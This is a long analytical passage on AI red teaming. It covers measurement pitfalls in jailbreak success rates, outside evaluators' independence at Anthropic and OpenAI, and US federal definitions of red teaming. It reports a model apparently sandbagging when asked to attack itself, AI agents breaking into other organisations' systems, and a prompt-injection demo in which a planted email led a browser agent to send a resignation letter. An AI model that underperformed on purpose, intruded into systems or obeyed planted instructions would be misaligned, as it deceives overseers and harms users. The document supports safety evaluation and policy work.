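Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions. The first, *conceptual coherence*, requires that the quantities behind the rates be worth comparing. In their medical analogy, nobody would judge a new treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate. The second, *measurement validity*, requires that the reported rates measure those quantities.

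Their example of incoherence is a comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2, an older Meta model. The method under study had a success rate of 89 percent and its rival 31 percent. But the first method produced 392 replies per request, from which a scoring program picked the most promising, while the rival got only one. If each reply has a 1 percent chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is about 98 percent. The gap may therefore reflect the extra attempts rather than a better method.

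They then tested simple repetition by sending 160 requests, without any jailbreak, to a small version of Llama 2 and taking 50 replies to each, using a setting that makes replies more varied. At least one reply counted as a success for 83 percent of the requests. The best of 17 specialised jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88 percent on the same model. The figures came from different judges, so they aren't strictly comparable either, but they suggest that anyone advertising a new attack should first show that it works better than sending the plain request 50 times.

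A rate can also be invalid because the requests aren't harmful. Many of those 160 came from categories that AI companies' usage policies restrict, but one only asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten were about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of these would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Several asked whether the model *could* write campaign material, so a model that only said yes might count as successfully attacked.

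The judge can distort a comparison between two models even if it is equally accurate on both. Suppose half of all attacks on each model succeed and the judge is right 80 percent of the time. On the first model, it correctly labels 90 percent of the successful attacks but also labels 30 percent of the failed ones as successes, so the reported success rate is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30, or 60 percent. On the second, it labels 76 percent of the successful attacks and 16 percent of the failed ones as successes, which gives 46 percent. The second model would look safer, although attacks succeed equally often on both.

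Real judges have disagreed by more than that. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24 percent for Claude Haiku and 40 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64 and 36 percent, which reversed the order. Newer work tries to tighten the criteria. *AMT-X* reports two success rates and bases its headline figure on whether someone could act on the reply, which would exclude a fictional recipe for a bomb.

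Chouldechova and colleagues don't apply these conditions to all red teaming. One example is enough for a tester who only wants to prove that a failure is possible. They object to using rates for comparisons that the rates can't support. They also note that automated methods make red teaming harder to distinguish from safety benchmarking, and they use "red teaming" broadly to cover jailbreaking, adversarial testing and related approaches.

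### Who chooses the goals

If adaptation is the test, an attacker model that learns from each reply is doing red teaming, and it often adapts more than a tired person working through a list of keywords. But it usually doesn't choose its own goals. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, the attacker could change any part of its approach, but its goals came from an existing benchmark, which also defined how to tell whether an attack had worked.

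That is enough for adversarial testing, in which someone deliberately tries to make a system fail, but not for open-ended harm discovery. If nobody puts a child's fever on the list, the attacker will not look for a wrong medicine dose, and the judge will not flag one that the chatbot gives by accident.

People can leave more of the choice of goals to the attacking model. Feffer and colleagues' broadest instructions, for example, named only a general kind of harm and left the specific requests to the model. People contributed only a few words to the goals, although they also decided what counted as success. In principle, a model could propose the kinds of harm too, and people would then only accept or reject its suggestions.

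The more red-teaming work people hand over to a model, the more that model's training matters. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, refusals affected 48 percent of tasks when the target had to write attacks on itself, compared with 14 percent when a separate attacker wrote them. One of the agents refused in under 4 percent of tasks but still wrote much less effective attacks. Kang and colleagues say this is consistent with sandbagging, though they can't establish a motive. A model that chose its own goals might similarly avoid the most dangerous ones, and readers of its report might not notice which were missing.

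## Red teaming that produces training data and red teaming as independent assessment

A developer with a collection of successful attacks can train its model to resist them, and someone else can use the same collection to judge how safe the model is and tell the public. People call both exercises red teaming. A developer gathering training data wants as many varied failures as it can get, while an assessor wants a judgement that outsiders have reason to believe, and can't reach one using attacks the model has already learned to refuse.

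### Collecting attacks to train on

Researchers were training models on attacks before the term "red teaming" became common. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) paid crowdworkers to write offensive messages that a detection program would mark as safe. They trained a new version of the program on those messages, then had workers attack that version. People trying to fool the program swore less and used more figurative language, so training on their messages helped it detect insults it would otherwise have missed.

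Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) did the same for whole conversations in *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*. Crowdworkers tried to get chatbots to say something offensive, producing more than 5,000 conversations. The researchers trained safer systems on most of them and kept some for testing. The attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected at Anthropic in 2022 became another source of data.

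By 2023, Meta was using the term "red teaming" for this kind of work. Touvron, Martin, Stone and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, attacked the model. Over several months, Meta used their conversations in training and then had people attack the new version.

A recent example is OpenAI's work on ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can read a user's email and act on it. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, published in December 2025, describes training an AI attacker to find prompt injections and then training the agent to resist the ones it found. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI reported that the updated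 agent detected the planted email, but this is little evidence of how it would handle new attacks.

Training on attacks also carries the red team's blind spots into the model. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* points out that decisions about which harms to include in a dataset affect the guardrails built afterwards.

### Attacks the model has not seen

Suppose the developer of the pharmacy's model collects 1,000 attacks that work. It trains the model on 800 and keeps the other 200 as a *held-out set*, which it doesn't use in training. It also hires new testers to attack the model before and after the training. The results, which are invented, might look like this:

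| Attacks | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| The 800 used in training | 100% | 1% |
| The 200 held out | 100% | 12% |
| New attempts by new testers | 40% | 30% |

The first two rows start at 100 percent because the collection includes only attacks that worked. For the same reason, such a collection is a poor measure of how safe the original model was. After training, the developer could truthfully say that its model resists almost 97 percent of the attacks its red team found. But the new testers, who can study the retrained model and change their approach, still succeed in nearly a third of their attempts.

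The held-out set is more informative than the training set, but it still overstates how well the model resists new attacks. If the developer splits the collection at random, the same testers and tricks appear in both parts. The developer would learn more by holding out everything from certain testers, or every attack of a certain type. The held-out set also becomes less informative with repeated use. A developer that tries twenty versions of its training and keeps the one with the best held-out score has partly fitted the model to those 200 attacks, even though it never trained on them.

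Meta published figures for both old and new attacks on Llama 2. On average, each new version refused 90 percent of the prompts that had worked in earlier rounds. Meta also counted how many successful new prompts each tester wrote per hour. For the smallest model, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. The training clearly helped, provided the later testers were as skilled and motivated as the earlier ones. But the 90 percent figure alone doesn't show that one person could still write several successful prompts in a working day.

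The gap can be much larger. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. The result isn't a pure measure of what a held-out set would reveal, because only some of the defences relied on training and the new attackers tried harder than the old ones. But it does show that a near-zero rate may mean little once attackers can respond to the defence.

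If outside assessors give the developer every attack they find, the developer can repair the model, but the assessors will need new attacks to judge the next version. If they keep their attacks secret, they can reuse them, but customers remain exposed to weaknesses the assessors know about. They could share some attacks and withhold similar ones to check whether a repair works beyond the shared examples. For this to work, the developer must be unable to collect the withheld attacks from its own records. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers outside laboratories "zero-data retention where needed", meaning OpenAI doesn't keep what they type.

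In the same document, OpenAI separates red teaming from independent assessment. It uses "red teaming" for work that tests safeguards in detail and supplies data for building evaluations, while third-party assessments check the company's claims about safety. When biology experts used a helpful-only version of GPT-5 to see how far it could help a novice, OpenAI called this "subject-matter expert probing" and said it was different from red teaming. Anthropic's similar work with biosecurity experts in 2023, however, appeared as a case study of red teaming.

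OpenAI had used the term more broadly a year earlier. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal, Lampe and Mishkin, 2024) gives red teaming several aims, including finding new risks, helping to create automated tests, and increasing public trust in risk assessments. Increasing public trust requires some independence from the developer, while finding new risks does not.

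### What makes a tester independent

In the arrangements that Ahmad and colleagues describe, the testers come from outside OpenAI, but OpenAI chooses them, decides which version of the model they get and writes their instructions. A tester can therefore be external without being very independent, because independence has several parts and a tester may have only some of them. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that findings may not apply to a later version of the model, and that testers with early access may gain an advantage over everyone else.

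The most obvious part of independence is financial. OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline, including METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. METR takes no payment for assessing risks, although companies give it access and free use of their models. In August 2026, it said it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can afford to refuse. A small firm that needs next year's contract might soften a report even if this year's fee is guaranteed.

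Access determines what a tester can find. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early statement about GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center, then METR's parent organisation. The Center said it would have to test the final version and do some further training of its own before anyone could reliably judge the model's dangerous abilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI later gave government institutes and private laboratories both early versions of its o3 model and the final release candidates.

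OpenAI also restricts what assessors can publish. It says it reviews their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the contract excerpts it released require written approval before any publication and don't list the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse. They also treat whatever an assessor discovers by using an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information, so an assessor who found something alarming before a launch would need the company's permission to warn anyone. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these clauses, since the contract makes its own terms confidential.

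The remaining part is the power to delay a release, which testers hardly ever have. The usual positions look roughly like this:

| Tester | Chosen by | Paid by | Access | Can publish | Can delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Developer | Developer | Widest | If the developer agrees | By persuading managers |
| Contracted outsiders | Developer | Usually the developer | What the contract allows | Usually after the developer's review | No |
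| Government institute, such as AISI | Government | Taxpayers | What the developer agrees to | Yes, within confidentiality limits | Not by itself |
| Unsolicited researchers | Themselves | Grants, rewards or nobody | Same as customers | Yes, at some risk of a ban or lawsuit | No |

An internal team is the least independent but may have the most influence, because it can talk to the people who decide on the launch. Researchers the developer didn't invite can write what they like, but they usually don't get access to the model until its public release.

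*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* reports two criticisms of internal teams. The testers may know too much about what the developer expects to find, and they tend to use the developer's categories of harm instead of those its users would choose. The paper proposes exercises open to the public. At the event for top scorers from NIST's contest, the developers hadn't picked the testers, but the four companies whose products the testers attacked had applied to take part, so a company with something to hide could have stayed away. A Singapore exercise covering nine countries and languages also produced data for building benchmarks, so a public exercise can provide data as well as an independent assessment.

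*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) focuses on researchers who test AI systems without being invited. It argues that AI is far behind software security in handling reports from outsiders. Like Majumdar and colleagues, it calls for a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected by a flaw. It also proposes standard forms for reporting flaws, and disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection for researchers. These measures would make independent findings much more useful, but would do less for someone who needs to examine a model before its release or find out how the company trained it.

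### The pledges of September 2026

After AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into other organisations' systems, the heads of both companies promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the commitment first, and Sam Altman of OpenAI followed on 12 September, promising "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with an independent auditor or evaluator.

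AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter backed by more than 100 researchers and others, sets out conditions for evaluators' independence. Evaluators should have full editorial control, and AI companies should neither own nor govern them. They should do no other significant business with the company and take no payment that depends on their findings, though the letter doesn't rule out payment altogether.

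The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm that it pays directly and with which it already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and shouldn't depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough that it may well pass that test, but it has the kind of business relationship that the letter warns against.

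On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR the promised access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may criticise these in public. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published.

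Other evaluators have more limited roles. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic plans three levels of access and would let evaluators at the upper two publish without approval. Evaluators described as embedded at Anthropic can therefore have very different degrees of independence.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had chosen METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and may set its own priorities within that run. The published terms for the next two can be compared with METR's at Anthropic:

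| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk staff, without customer data, legally privileged papers or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts |
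| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions | Redactions, and restrictions on using what employees say | Redactions, and nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. But Transluce takes no payment, will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give an uncensored report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce's published terms include no power to delay a release.

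Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly how the conditions limited its work. But Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

Goodfire's job looks more like the kind of red teaming in which outsiders help a developer improve its models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will help debug models during training, and that its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this seems a lot like contract work. It may be very useful, but listing it with the other three firms' work as "independent" assessment encourages readers to expect a verdict.

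### Whether close collaboration compromises the result

Developers argue that outsiders can't assess a modern model properly from a distance. OpenAI's best example is gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. The company tried to retrain the model to be dangerous, to find out whether a criminal could. Few organisations outside the large AI companies have the equipment or skill to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to examine its methods and results. It changed the experiment in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

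Anthropic adds that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. An evaluator who has seen the evidence can at least tell the public what it supports. This is a strong argument for giving evaluators access, but a weaker one for letting the company decide what they may report afterwards. Most of the criticism concerns the company's control over reporting and who gets to ask questions.

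Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. She told NPR that employees matter because they "tell you what you're missing." NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

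Staff may be reluctant to talk to assessors anyway. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, employees will probably remember the dismissals when deciding whether to tell an assessor about a problem.

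Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further, arguing that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of it. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's account of the terms largely agrees with what the assessors have published. The article also notes that investigators had little time after the Hugging Face attack. They spent six days at OpenAI in total and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

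Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme because the company started it voluntarily and chose credible organisations, but he says it doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge. That seems right on the published terms, and Transluce's description of its own access supports him. With METR, Anthropic has come much closer to what Altman pledged. METR's November report on how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research prompted calls for new regulation.

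Both companies still choose their evaluators and can choose others next time. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report on OpenAI while it still needs OpenAI's agreement to do the fuller assessment.

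## The definition in US Executive Order 14110 and its use by federal agencies

The Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined "AI red-teaming" and allowed the US government to require some developers to report their red teaming results. That power lasted almost fifteen months, until President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are there because the companies agreed to it. Before the revocation, several federal documents had copied or adapted the order's definition, and NIST still publishes some of them.

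### Section 3(d), clause by clause

Section 3(d) of the order defines AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which testers "often" carry out in a controlled setting and together with AI developers. It adds that dedicated red teams "most often" do the work, using adversarial methods to find problems such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or unwanted behaviour, limitations, and risks from misuse.

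Only the first sentence of the definition sets conditions. The word "structured" excludes an employee casually trying a few questions on a chatbot, but the order doesn't specify how much structure is enough. It also sets no requirement for red teams comparable to its definition of a testbed, which describes a facility for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing".

The phrase "to find flaws and vulnerabilities" specifies the purpose of the testing, so a demonstration for investors wouldn't qualify. It excludes little else, because the order's examples include "limitations", and almost any test of an AI system can reveal one. Checking whether a pharmacy's chatbot can add up the cost of three prescriptions would meet this part of the definition.

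The order defines red teaming as testing an "AI system", a term that covers more or less any software, hardware or tool that uses AI in whole or in part. An "AI model" is only a component. The definition therefore suits a finished product, such as a pharmacy's chatbot, better than the model underneath it, although the order's reporting duty, in section 4.2, applies to models.

Two qualifications make the definition wider still. The word "often" means that testers can work outside a controlled setting and without the developer. Similarly, "most often" means that dedicated teams and adversarial methods are not required. The drafters probably had such teams and methods in mind as the central case, but a company that departed from this practice would still have met the definition.

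### A quiz, a bounty and a break-in

The pharmacy chain's benchmark run of two thousand stored questions about drug interactions counts as red teaming under the order's definition because it is structured and the staff run it to find wrong answers. It is harder to include a general knowledge exam that a developer gives its model only to compare it with a rival's, since the developer isn't looking for flaws. The exam would count too if the developer also read through the wrong answers to see what needed fixing.

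A *bug bounty*, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws, may or may not count as a "testing effort." It has rules and a price list, but the outsiders decide what to test and when, and some may never report anything. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law thought the definition arguably covered bug bounties, as well as automated scanning and *penetration testing*, in which a client hires people to break into a particular system.

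Finally, suppose a developer hires hackers to try to copy a model's weights from its servers. Of the three exercises, this is the closest to what security professionals have long called red teaming, but it fits the order's definition least well. A server that stores weights doesn't have to use AI, so it may not be part of an "AI system". Section 4.2 of the order also required companies to report how they protected their weights separately from their red teaming results, under consecutive items. A developer could reasonably argue that the storage belongs to the system, and the exercise would then easily qualify, though it is strange that it needs this argument when a stored quiz does not.

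### Two shorter versions

In July 2024, NIST published *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), guidance that the order had asked for. It cites the order as the source of its definition of AI red teaming but keeps only the first sentence of the order's definition. NIST's online glossary takes its entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from this document. The entry has the same single sentence, so it doesn't mention an adversary, although the glossary defines an ordinary red team by its imitation of one.

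NIST kept the part of the definition that sets the conditions, so the cut is defensible as a legal reading. But it removes the only hint that red teaming usually involves an attack.

Red teaming has a narrower meaning in the body of the guidance than in its glossary. Booth and colleagues list six forms of testing for AI models: unit testing (checking small pieces of code separately), integration testing, penetration testing, red teaming, use case testing and adversarial testing. Under the glossary's definition, any of the other five could be red teaming if its purpose was to find flaws in an AI system. The guidance also covers only cybersecurity and leaves bias to other NIST documents, although the order gave discriminatory outputs as an example of what a red team might find.

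In February 2024, Carnegie Mellon University held a workshop to help NIST write guidelines on red teaming, and Elham Tabassi, a NIST official, opened the discussion. The university's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) says that the order defines red teaming as "a structured testing effort, using adversarial methods". This paraphrase merges the definition's two sentences and omits the words "most often", so it makes adversarial methods a requirement when the order only called them usual.

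The paraphrase was probably just an attempt to be brief, but it made an adversarial approach compulsory when the order's wording left it optional. This suggests what informed readers expected the definition to contain. The same paper reports that panellists at the workshop asked whether red teaming should involve an adversarial approach or focus on uncovering flaws.

| Exercise | Biden Administration's order | NIST's glossary | Carnegie Mellon University's paraphrase |
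|---|---|---|---|
| Stored questions about drug interactions | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Bug bounty | Probably counts | Probably counts | Probably counts |
| Break-in to copy the weights | Counts if the storage is part of the system | The same | The same |

### From flaws to capabilities

The reporting requirement in section 4.2 applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Until the Department of Commerce set its own technical conditions, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

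Companies had to report how their models performed in "relevant AI red-team testing" based on guidance from NIST. NIST had 270 days to write that guidance, but the Department of Commerce had only 90 days to impose the duty. For the time in between, the Biden Administration listed what companies should report. They had to include the results of any red teaming they had done on four subjects:

- making it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
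- finding weaknesses in software and writing programs that exploit them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- the possibility that the model could copy or spread itself

These are mostly things a model might be able to do, whereas section 3(d) is about things that might be wrong with it. For example, "vulnerabilities" in the definition are weaknesses in the AI system, but the second item on the list is about whether the model can find vulnerabilities in other people's software, which even a very secure model could do extremely well.

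The order also uses "performance" in two senses. In its definition of a dual-use foundation model, high performance at dangerous tasks makes a model a concern. In its reporting requirements, which cover safety measures that "improve performance on these red-team tests", better performance means a safer model. A helpful-only model that correctly answers 70 of 100 questions about chemical weapons has performed well in the first sense and badly in the second. A company that wrote only that its model had "performed well in red teaming" could mean either.

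The order's definition can cover both tests for flaws and tests for capabilities, because the last example in section 3(d) is risk from misuse, and a model that can help someone make a weapon clearly carries that risk. But this reading treats a capability as a flaw. Section 4.1 directed NIST to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating harmful capabilities, particularly in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and, as a separate task, to write guidelines for red teaming. The order's reporting duty nevertheless referred to tests for harmful capabilities as red teaming.

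The order also does not make clear whether the results should describe a model with or without its safeguards. A model counts as dual-use even if its developer releases it with safeguards, which suggests that the government wanted to know what it could do without them. But the request for mitigations that improve the results points towards the version with safeguards, so a careful company would have reported results for both.

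The order also required companies to report red teaming results rather than to do red teaming. For the topics on the interim list, it required the results of any red teaming "that the company has conducted", so a company that had never checked whether its model could copy itself had nothing to report on that subject. NIST's guidelines were to "enable" developers to red team their models, which didn't oblige anyone to do it. Once the guidelines existed, the government might have argued that companies had to produce results based on them, but the order didn't plainly require this.

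### The Commerce survey and the proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed to replace this single survey with regular reports. Under the proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), companies would notify the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they had carried out or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send them questions, which they would have 30 days to answer.

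Few companies would have had to do this. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and noted that no models then in use, or almost none, had reached the threshold for models.

The proposed rule kept both sentences of the order's definition almost word for word. The regulation itself called for information on performance in "relevant AI red-team testing", but left out the order's reference to NIST's guidance and its list of four subjects. The four subjects appeared only in the bureau's explanation of why it wanted the rule. The regulation's definition was therefore very broad, the word "relevant" was undefined, and companies would have had to wait for further questions.

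In its Federal Register explanation, the bureau also said it wanted to know about any "potentially dangerous capabilities" that developers had found, including the results of reliability tests "as well as" red teaming on the four subjects. This wording treats reliability tests as separate from red teaming, but under the definition in the same document, a structured test that looks for unreliable answers would be red teaming.

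The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), describes red teaming more simply, as efforts that "involve testing for dangerous capabilities". Its examples are helping with cyberattacks and making it easier for non-experts to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of these weapons, the order's interim list had mentioned only biological ones. The press release gives no indication that searching for discriminatory answers also met the legal definition.

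The press release may have simplified the rule, and "involve" doesn't have to mean "consist of", but at least one experienced organisation understood the rule in much the same way. In the Future of Life Institute's comments to the bureau, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry (2024) calls red teaming results vital to understanding the "offensive capabilities" of AI models. He also wanted companies to report unforeseen behaviour within a week, by which he meant dual-use capabilities that nobody would reasonably have expected. Section 3(d) gives unforeseen behaviour as an example of a flaw.

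Chaudhry also saw a problem with the word "results", because a company might report an average, which would hide rare successes. If a model gives useless advice on a pathogen 99 times and a workable plan once, its average score is close to zero, but the government needs to know about that one plan. He asked for the raw data or, failing that, the range and distribution of the results, along with any outliers the company had left out.

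Chaudhry also asked for anonymous profiles of the testers, including their expertise and any financial ties to the developer. Expertise matters because a failure to get dangerous biological information out of a model means little if nobody on the team could have recognised it. He requested the "deployment environment tested" as well, because the order had left unclear whether a low score came from a weak model or from strong safeguards, and this detail would have helped show which.

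### What NIST and the budget office did with the term

NIST's most detailed account of red teaming is in its 2024 guide to the risks of generative AI, known as AI 600-1. The guide gives NIST's own definition, a "structured testing exercise" that probes an AI system for flaws such as "inaccurate, harmful, or discriminatory outputs". The word "inaccurate" isn't in the order's definition, and adding it makes it even easier to count an ordinary accuracy test as red teaming.

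NIST places the definition under structured public feedback, where it lists red teaming with focus groups, surveys and field testing (watching how people use a system in realistic conditions). It describes four types of red teaming. One relies on members of the general public who would be expected to use the model and who bring their own experiences to the task, as in NIST's own public contest in autumn 2024. The others use experts, a mixture of experts and the public, or an AI system working with people.

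This has little to do with biological weapons. A few paragraphs later, NIST's guide describes red teaming again, as exercises to identify how a model could behave badly and how that could happen, and to "stress test safeguards". Neither description would lead a reader to expect a test of what a model can do without its safeguards.

A third NIST document, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), comes closer to what the Department of Commerce wanted. Known as AI 800-1, it is the second draft of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was then part of NIST. It cites the order's instruction to write red teaming guidelines as one basis, but its subject is how developers should anticipate, measure and reduce deliberate misuse. It excludes accidents, such as a chatbot giving a parent the adult dose of a medicine for a child. The guidelines consider only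 the additional risk that a model creates, and warn that testers find it hard to imitate the resources, time and skills of a real criminal.

On a web page about its work under the order, NIST lists the first draft of these guidelines, from July 2024, under a heading that covers evaluating capabilities, providing places to test, and developing guidelines for red teaming. NIST also lists Dioptra, software for measuring how attacks degrade an AI system, and ARIA, a programme for testing AI with attention to its effects on people, under that heading. On another page, NIST describes the task as developing guidelines for "AI evaluation and red-teaming". NIST doesn't specify on either page where evaluation ends and red teaming begins.

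NIST's guidance on red teaming was supposed to replace the order's interim list of four subjects. But AI 800-1 was still a draft when the order ended, and NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on it until 15 March 2025. The interim list therefore remained the clearest federal description of which results mattered.

The order also called for recommendations to agencies that use AI on "external testing for AI, including AI red-teaming for generative AI". According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a draft memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues instructions to federal agencies, reflected the order's definition of red teaming in section 3(d). OMB issued the final memorandum, M-24-10, in March 2024. The phrase "external testing" suggests that outsiders do the red teaming, but the definition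 allows a developer's own staff to do all of it.

### Whether the definition was too broad

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law objected that the order had turned red teaming into "an umbrella term for potentially many kinds of tests". Penetration testing, bug bounties, automated scanning and red teaming share a purpose but work differently and find different things, so an organisation needs more than one of them. If they all have the same name, someone may do one and believe that the rest are covered. The Center also feared that officials would rely too heavily on testing and neglect other protections, such as incident response plans.

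Evidence from the Carnegie Mellon workshop supports the objection. Hoda Heidari, a professor there, described her group's analysis of six red teaming exercises in the technology industry. Some used experts, some used a sample of the community, and some used language models as the attackers. Some organisations held a single round, while others used the first round to decide what to investigate next. All six exercises could meet the order's definition, so a reader couldn't tell from it which kind had taken place. Carnegie Mellon University reports that many of the exercises also had very broad targets, such as "harmful" behaviour in general. The vagueness seemed intended to encourage exploration, but it can lead testers to the risks that are easiest to explore.

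The main argument for a broad definition is that many serious harms are not security failures. The Center welcomed the order's recognition that testing for discrimination, bad advice and wrong calculations was valuable. A definition that required an adversary or a breach would have excluded these problems. But the Center complained that the order hardly considered independent researchers, who do much of this testing without the developer's permission.

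*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, proposes a process that goes beyond testing existing systems. It treats what counts as problematic behaviour, and who decides, as open questions. On this view, even the order's definition was too narrow, because a "testing effort" to find flaws "in an AI system" needs a system to test. A community that thinks a pharmacy shouldn't use a chatbot at all would have no part in the testing.

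Much of this dispute depends on what duties the law attaches to the term. A broad definition works poorly in a testing requirement because a company can choose the cheapest exercise that qualifies.

The order's broad definition was more sensible than its critics allowed, because the order's main requirement was to report, and a broad definition makes it harder to leave results out. Suppose a developer tests a helpful-only model on biology and gets an alarming result. Under a narrow definition, the developer could omit the result from its report by arguing that the test was a capability evaluation and involved no attack. That argument would be much weaker under the definition in section 3(d).

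By itself, the definition would have given companies little guidance on which of their many tests to include, and the government could have received many documents about minor errors. The list of four subjects solved most of that problem, so its absence from the text of the proposed regulation matters. The Center's warning also applies to anyone who borrows the definition for another purpose, because wording that suits a request for documents can work badly in a requirement to make a product safe.

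### After the revocation

The revocation ended the reporting duty and the instruction to NIST to write red teaming guidelines. The definition, which applied only for "purposes of this order", also lost its legal force. BIS had not finalised its rule, which relied on both the order and the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. The revocation did not change that law, so a later administration could ask for the same red teaming results if Congress keeps the relevant powers in force.

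Three days after the revocation, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which told officials to review what agencies had done under the Biden order and told OMB to revise memorandum M-24-10. OMB replaced the memorandum in April 2025. NIST's publications had never been binding, and the revocation didn't withdraw them. In March 2026, NIST's glossary still contained the one-sentence definition, which keeps the part of section 3(d) that says what red teaming is but omits the part about adversaries. That definition also matters outside the federal government because some state laws borrow NIST's terms.

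A later NIST document, AI 700-2, takes nearly the opposite approach and separates two levels of testing in its glossary. In "model testing", evaluators measure an AI application's capabilities with "a pre-defined set of prompts". In "red teaming", human testers use adversarial prompting or stress testing to find out whether the application stays within its guardrails.

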